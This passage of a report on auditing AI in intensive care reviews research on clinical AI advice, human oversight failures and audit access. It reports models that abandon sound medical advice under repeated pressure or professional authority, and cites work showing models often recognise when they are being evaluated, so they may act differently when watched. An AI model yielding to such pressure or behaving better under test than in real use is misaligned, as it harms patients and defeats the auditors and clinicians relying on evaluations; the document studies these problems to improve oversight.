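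Most of the inappropriate advice came after the first answer, so a test that stops there would miss it. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases at its first response, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn. In 112 matched cases about older adults, it made no clear difference whether the patient or an adult child asked for the worse treatment, and the models often did not ask what the patient wanted. If the woman's husband kept pressing for a treatment she had refused, a model like these might give way to him as readily as to her. Another model judged nearly all the conversations, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of them also found that the models switched their advice more often under pressure.

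Professional authority may have a similar effect. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about fake bus stops, which some nursing homes use to calm people with dementia who try to leave. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 7 for ethical quality when the question was neutral, but 4 when it came from a ward manager who wanted help installing a stop. Mistral Large's score fell from 6 to 0.2. But the manager asked how to install the stop, not whether it was right, so the change in question explains part of the drop.

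There is little evidence on whether models agree with ethicists. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr et al., 2025) compared three older models with five physicians on 44 cases about patient autonomy, including capacity and refusal of treatment. The models matched the physicians' majority on 22 to 27 cases, and on 38 to 40 after the researchers improved the instructions.

That improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers kept refining the instructions on the same 44 cases until the results stopped improving. In one case, a teacher brings a 9-year-old to hospital with a broken elbow. The original question was whether the surgeon could proceed with non-urgent surgery, and the refined one was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The new wording hints at the answer, and a doctor with a real patient would not know which hint to add.

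### Scoring the advice, and models that recognize a test

*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) provides a common way to score an AI's advice. Its 21 items cover six areas: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. Reviewers check, for example, whether the advice is accurate, states any uncertainty, reflects the urgency of the case and takes account of the patient's values and goals.

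Forty-two experts, 25 of them from Taiwan, chose the items by vote, and no patients or relatives took part. All 42 considered accuracy necessary, but patient-centered care was among the items they agreed on least. They dropped an item on alternative options because they judged that other items covered it. For the woman, an alternative such as a ten-day trial of treatment could be the most useful part of the advice. Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked scores to patients' outcomes, so a high score shows only that advice meets the panel's standards.

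All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way on a ward. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, far above chance but below the human rate of 92%. A model that recognizes a tidy ethics case as a test may be more careful with it than with a real patient's messy notes. Auditors should therefore compare test results with logs from silent running and real use. This concern does not apply to a simple controller with fixed constants.

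### Can a human supervisor catch the errors?

Human supervision can fail through automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine. The FDA also warns of complacency, which is watching the machine less often or less carefully because it seems reliable, and skill degradation, which is the loss of abilities that people no longer practice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* adds that automation bias can lead people either to follow bad advice or to do nothing because the machine did not prompt them. Failing to act is especially dangerous when the patient cannot call for help.

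*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real systems may make fewer errors, which would harm fewer patients but could also make each error harder to notice.

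*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made decisions less accurate than those people made alone. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. A nurse can check a claim about blood pressure with a cuff, but has no comparable way to check a claim that an unconscious patient would refuse dialysis.

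Results from ordinary practice are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. But an overall comparison of notes could miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a serious error.

Supervisors can also reject correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Having a person supervise a model therefore does not guarantee that the final decision will follow the better judgment.

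The evidence on lost skills is newer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centers could explain the fall, but the result is a concern for anesthesia, where staff must take over quickly if a controller stops.

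Training has not stopped AI errors from misleading physicians. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomized 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language model advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The FDA suggests simulating automation failures and missed alarms for staff, which seems more promising than a lecture, but the agency gives no results.

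On-screen explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes they increase trust in wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. The participants were online volunteers choosing food, so hospitals would need to repeat the test with clinicians. The method suits a decision about life support, where a doctor has time to write down a judgment first, but not a dose that changes every few seconds.

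### Who should audit, and with what access?

A manufacturer has a financial interest in finding that its system works, and a hospital that bought the system may share that interest, so the main auditor should be independent of both. HealthExec's *AI in the ICU* reports that a panel of 22 critical-care specialists agreed in 2025 that AI in intensive care needs specialized oversight. An audit team would need an intensive-care doctor and nurse, a software engineer, a statistician, and someone who represents patients and families. It would also need an ethicist if the system searches advance directives.

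The auditors would need access to:

- the specification, every software version and a history of changes
- complete logs, along with recordings from monitors the system did not control
- a working copy of the exact version used, so that they can change an input and run it again
- the patient's directive, relevant notes and, with permission, interviews with recovered patients and relatives
- staffing records, which show whether anyone was free to answer an alarm

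Manufacturers may object that giving auditors access exposes trade secrets, and families may object to strangers reading private messages. Auditors can work on a secure computer inside the hospital and see only the records that a case requires. A summary written by the manufacturer is not enough, because it can leave out the cases that matter.

Hospitals should also keep the system's records on a patient until the patient or a representative has had a fair chance to review them. The EU AI Act will require hospitals using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for a patient who may be in a coma for longer.

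Auditors need the power to act on what they find. If a monthly sample shows that the sedation system has repeatedly raised the dose in patients who were in pain, the auditors should be able to make the hospital return to manual control that day, with enough staff to do it safely.
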